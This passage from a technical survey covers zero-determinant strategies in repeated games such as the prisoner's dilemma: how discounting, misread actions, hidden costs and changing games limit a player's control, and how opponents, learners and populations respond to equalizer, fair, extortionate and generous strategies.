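In each fraction, the numerator measures how far Y can move φ while X keeps to one mixed action, and the denominator measures how far X can move φ by switching. In the earlier game with gifts worth 6, 3 and 0, X can change Y's payoff by 6 and Y can change it by only 1, so X needs a discount factor of at least 1/6. Dimou and McAvoy also prove that if X can enforce a relation at one discount factor, X can enforce it at every higher one, so making a game longer never removes control.

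### Equal payoffs in a game that ends

For equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the kind action because it gives X a lead of 0 or 5, and cooperating is the harsh one because it gives X a lead of −5 or 0. The formula gives a minimum discount factor of 5/5 = 1, which matches the earlier result that exact equality needs an undiscounted game.

X cannot guarantee equal payoffs in a discounted game because no opening move works against every opponent. If Y always defects, X falls behind whenever X cooperates and never catches up, so X must defect in every round, including the first. If Y always cooperates, X gets ahead whenever X defects, so X must cooperate in every round, including the first. This conflict disappears in an undiscounted game because the first round has no effect on the long-run average.

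Tit-for-tat still comes close to equality in a long game. If X opens with cooperation with probability p₀, and y is Y's discounted rate of cooperation, then

$$\pi_Y-\pi_X=5\,(1-\delta)\,(p_0-y).$$

| Discount factor | Average number of rounds | Largest gap, opening with C | Largest gap, opening at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
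| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

No strategy can guarantee a smaller gap than tit-for-tat with a random opening. If X cooperates in the first round with probability p₀, then whatever it does later, it finishes at least 5(1 − δ)p₀ behind a constant defector and at least 5(1 − δ)(1 − p₀) ahead of a constant cooperator. The larger of these two gaps is at least 2.5(1 − δ).

### Misread actions

X also loses control by misreading what Y did. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player privately sees a good or bad signal of the other's action. X's signal is wrong with probability η. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and signal, and T, R, P and S below are expected payoffs. Mamiya and colleagues hold these fixed as η changes, so any loss of control comes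 from misreading alone.

If X uses (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) in an undiscounted game and misreads one action in ten, a constant cooperator gets 1.84 and a constant defector gets 2.13, because X sometimes punishes the cooperator and rewards the defector by mistake. Both opponents get 2 again if X responds more sharply to what it sees, with probabilities of about 0.77, 0, 0.65 and 0.27.

Sharper responses have a cost. For Y to gain nothing by defecting against a cooperating X, the difference between X's responses to the two signals must be worth (T − R)/(1 − 2η) to Y. A cooperating Y suffers X's response to the bad signal in a fraction η of rounds, which lowers the highest payoff X can guarantee. Similarly, a defecting Y sometimes benefits from X's response to the good signal, which raises the lowest payoff to which X can hold Y. The targets that remain are

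$$P+\frac{\eta\,(P-S)}{1-2\eta}\;\le\;K\;\le\;R-\frac{\eta\,(T-R)}{1-2\eta}.$$

With the usual payoffs, this range is 1.125 to 2.75 at an error rate of 10% and 1.33 to 2.33 at 20%. It shrinks to a single value, 5/3, when

$$\eta=\frac{R-P}{T+R-P-S}=\frac27,$$

or about 29%. Above this rate, X has no memory-one equalizer.

Errors also raise the minimum discount factor, from 1/2 to 2/(4 − 7η) with the usual payoffs. At an error rate of 20% this is 0.77, or 4.3 rounds on average instead of 2. Mamiya and colleagues give numbers for a donation game in which cooperating costs 0.5 and gives the other player 1.5:

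| Error rate η | Minimum discount factor | Values X can fix for Y | Smallest slope χ without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 1.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 13 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 only | none |

(Their appendix excludes the borderline rate because a formula there divides by zero. Their numerical example includes it, and direct calculation confirms that an equalizer exists.)

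The last column concerns the relation π_X − κ = χ(π_Y − κ), where χ = 1 means equal payoffs. With any error, the smallest possible χ is above 1, so no memory-one strategy is exactly fair. To match a constant cooperator's payoff, X must never stop cooperating after CC. X sometimes misreads CC as CD, so it must also keep cooperating after what looks like CD. Likewise, to match a constant defector's payoff, X must never start cooperating after DD or DC. X therefore repeats its opening move forever, which is not fair. Errors also rule out κ = P and κ = R, so extortionate and generous strategies are impossible too.

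As with discounting, small errors cause only small gaps between the players' payoffs. If X plays tit-for-tat and misreads Y's action with probability η, and Y cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, Y finishes ahead by 5η(1 − 2y) per round, which is at most 0.05 when X misreads one action in a hundred. Errors have a larger effect on how much the players earn. Two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation but misread each other independently average 2.25 per round in the long run instead of 3, however rare the errors, because a misreading sets off retaliation that lasts until another misreading.

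These limits apply to memory-one strategies. In an undiscounted game, X can overcome them with a version of the record-keeping equalizer that Boerlijst and colleagues described. X cooperates when its estimate of Y's total is below target and defects otherwise. X needs to know the error rate to make unbiased estimates. With η = 0.1, after cooperating, X credits Y with 2.75 points if Y seemed to cooperate and 5.25 if Y seemed to defect. These credits average 3 when Y really cooperated and 5 when Y defected. The error in X's running total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the error per round shrinks to zero. X can therefore hold Y's average at any value from 1 to 3 for any error rate below one half, and can equalize the payoffs by keeping a similar estimate of the lead. Longer memory helps X only when it sees some actions incorrectly.

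### Costs that X cannot see

X can also lose control when part of Y's payoff depends on something hidden. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) pair each player's action with a value, either cooperation or defection, that the other player never sees. A player who cooperates while valuing defection loses ε₁ from their payoff, and one who defects while valuing cooperation loses ε₂. They compare these losses to the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Players can change their values from round to round as part of their strategy.

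Liu and colleagues prove that ZD strategies no longer exist when players' payoffs include such costs. No other kind of strategy can enforce a relation that involves Y's payoff either. Suppose two opponents always cooperate, but one values cooperation and the other values defection. X sees the same actions from both and treats them the same, but the second gets ε₁ less per round, so X can't give both the same payoff.

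X can still enforce one-sided limits on the payoffs. Liu and colleagues define a *negative determinant strategy* as one that keeps a combination of the two payoffs below zero, and a *positive determinant strategy* as one that keeps it above zero. X can use the first kind to hold Y's payoff below a chosen value and the second to earn more than Y. Their theorem guarantees that such strategies exist when ε₁ and ε₂ are far enough apart and X's probabilities meet a further condition.

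Ordinary equalizers already provide a bound of this kind, whatever the size of the costs. If X plays the equalizer for K = 2, Y averages exactly 2 from the actions, minus any internal costs. Y's payoff therefore lies between 2 minus the larger of the two costs and 2. Similarly, if X plays tit-for-tat and always values the action it takes, X has no internal cost and never averages less than Y. Y can use the hidden costs only to lower its own payoff, so X keeps the upper limit on that payoff but loses the lower one.

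### Games that alternate

The stage game itself may change between rounds. In the *periodic prisoner's dilemma* that Nakamura and Ueda study, two stage games alternate and the players swap positions each time, as baseball teams alternate between batting and fielding. Y's payoff in state 2 is what X would get in state 1 with the players' actions swapped. Neither stage game has to be a prisoner's dilemma, but the game formed by averaging their payoffs is.

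Suppose the average payoffs are the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection both swing by 3 in X's favour in state 1 and by 3 against X in state 2, while the other two stay constant. For example, mutual cooperation gives X 6 and Y 0 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. X's lead is then:

| X's action | State 1, Y cooperates | State 1, Y defects | State 2, Y cooperates | State 2, Y defects |
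|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +6 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Defect | +5 | +6 | +5 | −6 |

This game has no fair ZD strategy, even though it meets a simple extension of the two-action condition. The extension requires one combination of action and state that never leaves X behind and another that never leaves X ahead. Here X is always ahead after defecting in state 1 and always behind after cooperating in state 2, but X can't choose the state.

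A fair ZD strategy would give each combination of action and state a weight, and X's lead in each round would equal the expected change in weight. If X plays the action with the larger weight in state 1 and Y matches it, X leads by 6. The expected weight therefore rises by 6, so at least one action that X may take next, in state 2, has a weight at least 6 higher. If X takes that action and Y plays the opposite one, X's lead is at least −5. The expected weight for the following round, back in state 1, is then at least 1 above the largest weight available there, which is impossible.

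Nakamura and Ueda's exact condition compares X's four possible leads in state 1. The leads after CC and DD form one pair, and the leads after CD and DC form the other. A fair ZD strategy exists exactly when the range between one pair contains the range between the other:

| Swing in mutual-cooperation payoff | Swing in mutual-defection payoff | Leads after CC and DD | Leads after CD and DC | Fair ZD strategy |
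|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −5 and +5 | Yes |
| +3 | −3 | +6 and −6 | −5 and +5 | Yes |
| +3 | +3 | +6 and +6 | −5 and +5 | No |

In the second row, tit-for-tat itself is fair. Tit-for-tat is fair exactly when the two pairs of leads have the same sum. Nakamura and Ueda also simulated a game in which the mutual-cooperation payoff swings by 2 and the other three by 1. The leads are +4 and +2 for the first pair, which sum to 6, and −3 and +7 for the second, which sum to 4. Tit-for-tat is therefore not fair in this game, although a fair ZD strategy exists. Y can gain 2 points on tit-for-tat every four rounds by repeatedly defecting for two rounds and then cooperating for two, with the first defection in state 1.

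To prevent this, X has to respond differently in the two states:

| Last outcome (X, Y) | X's probability of cooperating in state 1 | X's probability of cooperating in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 |
| CD | 2/5 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | 5/7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

X may not need to know how the states change if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection don't swing. If the swings in the other two payoffs also add up to no more than T − S, cooperating never puts X ahead in either state and defecting never puts X behind. Nakamura and Ueda show that X then has a fair strategy that works even if the states follow another pattern or change at random.

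In the failing case, X can still equalize the payoffs without a ZD strategy by cooperating with probability 1/12 in state 1 and 11/12 in state 2. Whatever Y does, X's expected lead is 61/12 in state 1 and −61/12 in state 2, and the two cancel. The proof that no fair ZD strategy exists lets Y choose the best reply to the action X took, which Y can't do during play because both players move at once.

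### Several games at once

Control is harder when the game changes between rounds because X can't choose which game comes next. If X and Y play several games at once in every round, control in one game can make up for a lack of it in another, though Ueda showed that X needs control in at least one. A game's *margin* measures this control. It is the highest payoff X can guarantee Y with a single action, minus the lowest cap X can put on Y's payoff with a single action. X has a ZD equalizer in a single game exactly when the game's margin is zero or more.

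| Game | Most X can guarantee Y | Lowest limit X can put on Y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Coordination | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Margins add up across games, so X has a ZD equalizer for a combination of games exactly when the margins total zero or more. This is impossible if every margin is negative. In Ueda's example, the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies together have a margin of zero, so X can fix Y's total payoff only at 2. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock together have a margin of 1, so X can fix Y's total anywhere from 3 to 4, even though deadlock alone allows no control.

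X can also enforce relations that link the games. Ueda shows that X can sometimes fix the sum of its own payoff in one prisoner's dilemma and Y's payoff in another. With the usual payoffs in both games, the only value X can fix is 4. The sum is at least 1 + 3 if X defects in the first game and cooperates in the second, and at most 3 + 1 if X does the opposite. X can fix this sum even though it can't fix its own payoff in the first game alone.

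The condition for fair strategies is stricter. Ueda concludes that a combination of symmetric two-player games has a fair ZD strategy only if every one of the games has one. In a symmetric game, no single action by X can guarantee that X leads or that X falls behind, because Y can tie by choosing the same action. The margin for X's lead is therefore at most zero in each game, so no game can make up for a shortfall in another.

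This rules out a fair ZD strategy for the prisoner's dilemma played alongside rock-paper-scissors. Here too, mixed actions avoid the problem. In an undiscounted game, X can play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and choose at random in rock-paper-scissors, which gives both players the same expected total.

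## What control does to the opponent's incentives

An equalizer fixes Y's average payoff, so Y has no incentive to choose one strategy over another, even though X's payoff depends on that choice. Under a fair strategy, Y can affect its own payoff, but can raise it only by raising X's by the same amount.

### The slope of the payoff relation

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes each enforced relation by its *slope*, the change in Y's payoff for each one-point rise in X's payoff. A fair strategy has a slope of 1, and an equalizer has a slope of 0. Extortionate and generous strategies have a slope of 1/χ, between 0 and 1. Strategies that ignore Y's moves have negative slopes.

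The slope determines whether Y gains or loses by helping X. With the usual payoffs, a Y who switches from always defecting to always cooperating changes the averages as follows:

| X's strategy | Slope | Change for Y | Change for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −2/3 | −2 | +3 |
| Always defect | −1/4 | −1 | +4 |
| Equalizer, K = 2 | 0 | 0 | +2.92 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 1/3 | +0.77 | +2.31 |
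| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 1/3 | +0.91 | +2.73 |
| Fair | 1 | +2 | +2 |

X gains from Y's cooperation in every row. In the first two, Y loses by cooperating and so is tempted to defect. An equalizer removes that temptation but gives Y no reason to cooperate.

Very small influences can then decide what Y does. Suppose the effort of cooperating lowers Y's payoff by 0.01 points per round. Against the equalizer, Y now does best by always defecting, and X averages 0.75. If Y instead enjoys cooperating, and this raises Y's payoff by the same amount, Y always cooperates and X averages 3.67. Against tit-for-tat, each defection loses Y at least 1 point in the long run, so an effort worth 0.01 points doesn't change Y's best reply.

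A fair strategy can also guide an opponent who knows nothing about it and learns by trial and error. If Y cooperates with a fixed probability y in every round, both players average

$$1+3y-y^2$$

against tit-for-tat. This rises steadily from 1 at y = 0 to 3 at y = 1, so a learner who changes y in small steps, keeping the changes that pay, ends up cooperating all the time. Against an equalizer, the same learner finds that no change makes any difference.

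Y has to judge by long-run payoffs. A learner who compares only the current round's payoffs will defect against tit-for-tat, because defecting gives a higher payoff in every round. The firms in the Cournot simulations learned this way.

### What learning opponents did

*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) studies how X could learn a fair strategy from experience and what a self-interested learner would then do. A *stochastic game* is a repeated game in which the stage game can change between rounds.

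X trains two neural networks together. One outputs X's probabilities for each action, and the other assigns each action a weight, as in the definition of a ZD strategy. Training reduces the mismatch between the quantity X wants to control and the expected change in weight. If the mismatch reaches zero, X has a strategy that enforces the relation. X doesn't try to maximize its own payoff during training.

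In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99, X trained for equal payoffs against 100 random opponents, one after another, none of whom learned. Exact equality is impossible in a discounted game, but X learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, and against 10,000 random opponents the two players' payoffs were nearly equal.

McAvoy and colleagues then paired X with a learner that used *policy gradient*, a method that repeatedly adjusts a strategy to raise its own expected payoff. They made the game harder by adding several rounds in which nobody could earn anything after each round of the prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs rose on average across 100 runs, but some runs quickly reached mutual cooperation while others stalled at low payoffs.

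McAvoy and colleagues examined a stalled run in which X had already learned a strategy that made the two payoffs nearly equal. Y would have gained by cooperating more but didn't learn to. They attribute this to the learning method rather than to X's strategy. That seems right, but Y's failure still limits X's payoff, because a fair X earns only as much as Y does.

A player can also get a learner to cooperate without enforcing an exact relation. In one example, a learner facing win-stay, lose-shift ended up cooperating, though this could take a long time and X's payoff could fall in the meantime. Against tit-for-tat, both payoffs rose throughout. In the game with small and large gifts, X aimed for a generous relation that no strategy can enforce there. X still learned a strategy against which a self-interested opponent does best by settling on mutual small gifts, the best symmetric outcome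 in that game. The advantage of an exact fair relation is that X earns as much as Y even if Y stops learning halfway.

### Equalizers in equilibrium

If both players use equalizers, neither can gain by switching strategies, because each has fixed the other's payoff. Two equalizers therefore form a Nash equilibrium. In the undiscounted prisoner's dilemma, each player can choose any target from 1 to 3 for the other, so every pair of payoffs in that range is an equilibrium outcome, including 3 for X and 1 for Y.

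In these equilibria, neither player would gain or lose anything by switching strategies. Although this indifference may make the equilibria seem weak, it solves a difficult problem in games with *private monitoring*, where neither player knows what the other saw, as in the earlier game with misread actions.

Suppose both players plan to cooperate until they see a defection and to defect from then on. After the first round, Y sees what looks like a defection. The plan has X cooperating in that round, so Y concludes that the signal was probably wrong. X probably saw Y cooperate and will keep cooperating, so Y does better to ignore the signal than to start defecting. But if Y ignores bad signals, X can defect without being punished. Each player therefore has to guess what the other has seen and what the other believes about their own signals.

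Against an equalizer, none of these guesses matters, because Y can't change its expected payoff from the rest of the game. Y is therefore willing to follow any strategy, including an equalizer of its own, whatever it believes X has seen. When both players use equalizers, economists call the result a *belief-free equilibrium*. Michele Piccione, in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (2002), and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), constructed such equilibria ten years before Press and Dyson's paper. They showed that patient players can come close to full cooperation if their signals are accurate enough.

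The range of targets under observation errors, given in the previous section, shows how close. With the usual payoffs and no discounting, the highest payoff that each player can fix for the other is 2.98 if they misread one action in a hundred and 2.75 if they misread one in ten. At the higher error rate, both players can use this strategy:

| Own last action | What the other seemed to do | Probability of cooperating next |
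|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 1 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 0.13 |
| Defected | Cooperate | 1 |
| Defected | Defect | 0.57 |

Both then average 2.75, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players who misread each other. Unlike tit-for-tat players, they often cooperate again after mutual defection.

An equalizer can sustain cooperation between two players who both use one. But neither player earns more by choosing an equalizer's exact probabilities, so their payoffs don't explain why they would choose them.

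### Evolving populations

Evolutionary models test how well a strategy survives when players copy or inherit whichever strategy earns the most. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) ran their main tests on an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which is the strategy that holds opponents' payoffs at 2, slowed down by raising W to 100.

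Everyone earns 2 against this equalizer, including other equalizers. When equalizers compete with a rival strategy, the two types therefore differ only in how much they earn from meeting the rival. The equalizer spreads if it earns more against the rival than the rival earns against its own kind:

| Rival | Equalizer against rival | Rival against its own kind | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
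| Always defect | 0.75 | 1 | Rival |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.45 | 3 | Rival |
| "General cooperator" | 2.125 | 2.11 | Equalizer |
| Always cooperate | 3.67 | 3 | Equalizer |

The equalizer outscores win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 whenever they meet, yet it dies out because players using win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 from each other. Adami and Hintze confirmed this by simulating 1,024 players, each facing eight randomly chosen others. In averages over 40 runs, equalizers declined whether they started as 40% or 60% of the population.

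The general cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), had emerged in Adami and Hintze's earlier simulations. The equalizer narrowly beats it when strategies can't mutate. But when they started with a population of equalizers and let each probability mutate 1% of the time, the population evolved into general cooperators within about 500 generations. Mutating an equalizer almost never produces another equalizer, so the population steadily loses the ability to fix opponents' payoffs.

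Choosing a different target wouldn't protect equalizers from constant defectors. Against a constant defector, an equalizer with target K earns 1 − (K − 1)/4, which is below 1 for every K above 1. Defectors earn 1 from each other and K from equalizers. Even equalizers with K = 3, who earn 3 from each other, would slowly lose ground to defectors.

Extortioners fail for a different reason than equalizers do. When two extortioners meet, they hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Generous strategies do much better. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), found that many of them are robust, meaning that selection doesn't favour any mutant that appears in a population using them.

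The slope helps to explain the difference. Suppose all N players in a population enforce the same slope s and earn a payoff κ from each other. A mutant appears with the same slope but a slightly higher κ, by an amount d. Solving the two players' enforced relations together shows that, when the mutant meets one of the others,

$$\text{the mutant gains }\frac{s\,d}{1+s}\quad\text{and the other player gains }\frac{d}{1+s}.$$

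The mutant gains from every opponent, but each of the others meets the mutant in only one of its N − 1 pairings, so the mutant does better than the others if the slope s is greater than 1/(N − 1). In a population of 100, a slope just above 0.01 is enough. In a population of two, the mutant only matches the other player's gain, even against a fair strategy. An equalizer has a slope of 0, so a mutant gains nothing by treating others more generously.

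Hilbe and colleagues find that large populations with a positive slope evolve towards generous strategies, while those with a negative slope evolve towards defection. Extortioners rarely last, but they help a population escape constant defection, because they do as well as the defectors around them and reward anyone who starts to cooperate. Excluding extortioners from the simulations lowered average payoffs at every population size.

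A more recent study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also favours generosity. It added eight ZD strategies to seven well-known ones in 20-round games, and the average payoff fell from 2.15 to 1.93. When players could copy successful strategies, one generous ZD strategy survived alongside two forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. The other ZD strategies almost disappeared, and the average payoff rose to 2.90.

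Fair strategies fall in between. Nakamura and Ueda state that a fair strategy can invade any other through *neutral drift*, spreading by chance because it does neither better nor worse. This is true in a population of two, where a fair player always ties with its only opponent. In a larger population, the residents also play each other and can earn more from those matches. For example, if everyone plays win-stay, lose-shift and opens with defection, they soon settle into cooperation and average 3. A tit-for-tat player who joins them gets stuck in a three-round cycle with each opponent, in which both average 2. The newcomer ties every match but earns less than the residents.

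### Human opponents

The two experiments with human participants described earlier tested extortion and generosity. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that people find extortioners harder to discipline when the more competitive player earns a bonus. None of these experiments used an equalizer.

It is hard to predict how people would respond to an equalizer, because their own payoff is the same whatever they do. Resentment could affect their choices more than it does against an extortioner. Against the extortionate strategy with χ = 3, a person who refuses to cooperate at all lowers X's payoff by 2.73 points per round and their own by 0.91. Against the equalizer with K = 2, the same refusal lowers X's payoff by 2.92 and leaves the person's own unchanged. A person who wanted to be kind to X could likewise do so without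 lowering their own payoff.

### Whether control is worth its cost

One objection is that controlling Y's payoff gives X no guaranteed benefit and can leave X worse off. If Y always defects, the equalizer with K = 2 earns X only 0.75, while X could get 1 by defecting too. But X has to keep to the strategy, or Y's payoff is no longer fixed.

The same commitment can benefit X if Y responds to incentives. Freeman Dyson summarized the result as "The winning strategy: go to lunch" in the introduction to the Edge discussion of Press and Dyson's paper. X chooses a strategy, stops adjusting it and leaves Y to adapt. If X plays a fair strategy and Y learns well, both players end up getting 3. X then has to resist defecting to get 5 for a round. McAvoy and colleagues describe the drawback of their approach as X "effectively removing itself from the game". Against an opponent who always defects, however,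 X loses nothing in the long run by playing a fair strategy, because X also ends up defecting and gets 1, the most anyone can get against such an opponent.

Economists study commitment through *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. They usually assume that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers. This assumption matters a great deal for an equalizer, against which every reply is equally good:

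| Target K | X's average if Y picks the worst reply for X | X's average if Y picks the best reply for X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

With K = 1 and a helpful follower, X gets 4.33, the most it could get from any Y who insists on at least 1. X can avoid relying on Y's goodwill by playing an extortionate strategy with χ = 10, which makes full cooperation the only reply that maximizes Y's payoff. X then averages 4.13 and Y averages 1.31. If X is sure that Y cares only about its own payoff, a small positive slope is therefore a better commitment than a slope of zero.

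An equalizer makes more sense when X's main aim is to limit what Y gets, as in security. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2024), in *Equalizer Zero-Determinant Strategy in Discounted Repeated Stackelberg Asymmetric Game*, propose equalizers for a defender who leads and an attacker who follows. The defender's best commitment can be very hard to compute, because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of states in the game. An equalizer restricts the attacker's expected payoff without that computation. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on its performance relative to the best commitment, and test it in simulations of drones and of *moving target defence*, in which a defender keeps changing a system so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned about it. The more closely the attacker's gain matches the defender's loss, the less the defender has to worry about its own payoff, because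 fixing the attacker's payoff largely fixes the defender's too.

Control over other players' payoffs is useful to X when X's own payoff is made up of them. Barlo and İmren (2016), in *On Regulation with Zero–Determinant Strategies*, model a regulator and two countries that each choose high, medium or low carbon emissions. The regulator announces a target for total emissions, and what the countries pay for emitting depends on this target and on the publicly observed emissions. The regulator's own payoff is the negative of a weighted average of the two countries' payoffs. By fixing that average, the regulator also fixes its own payoff, which no player can do in the prisoner's dilemma. Barlo and İmren give conditions under which the regulator can fix the average, and a simple schedule of emission costs that lets it reach the highest payoff available to a ZD strategy.
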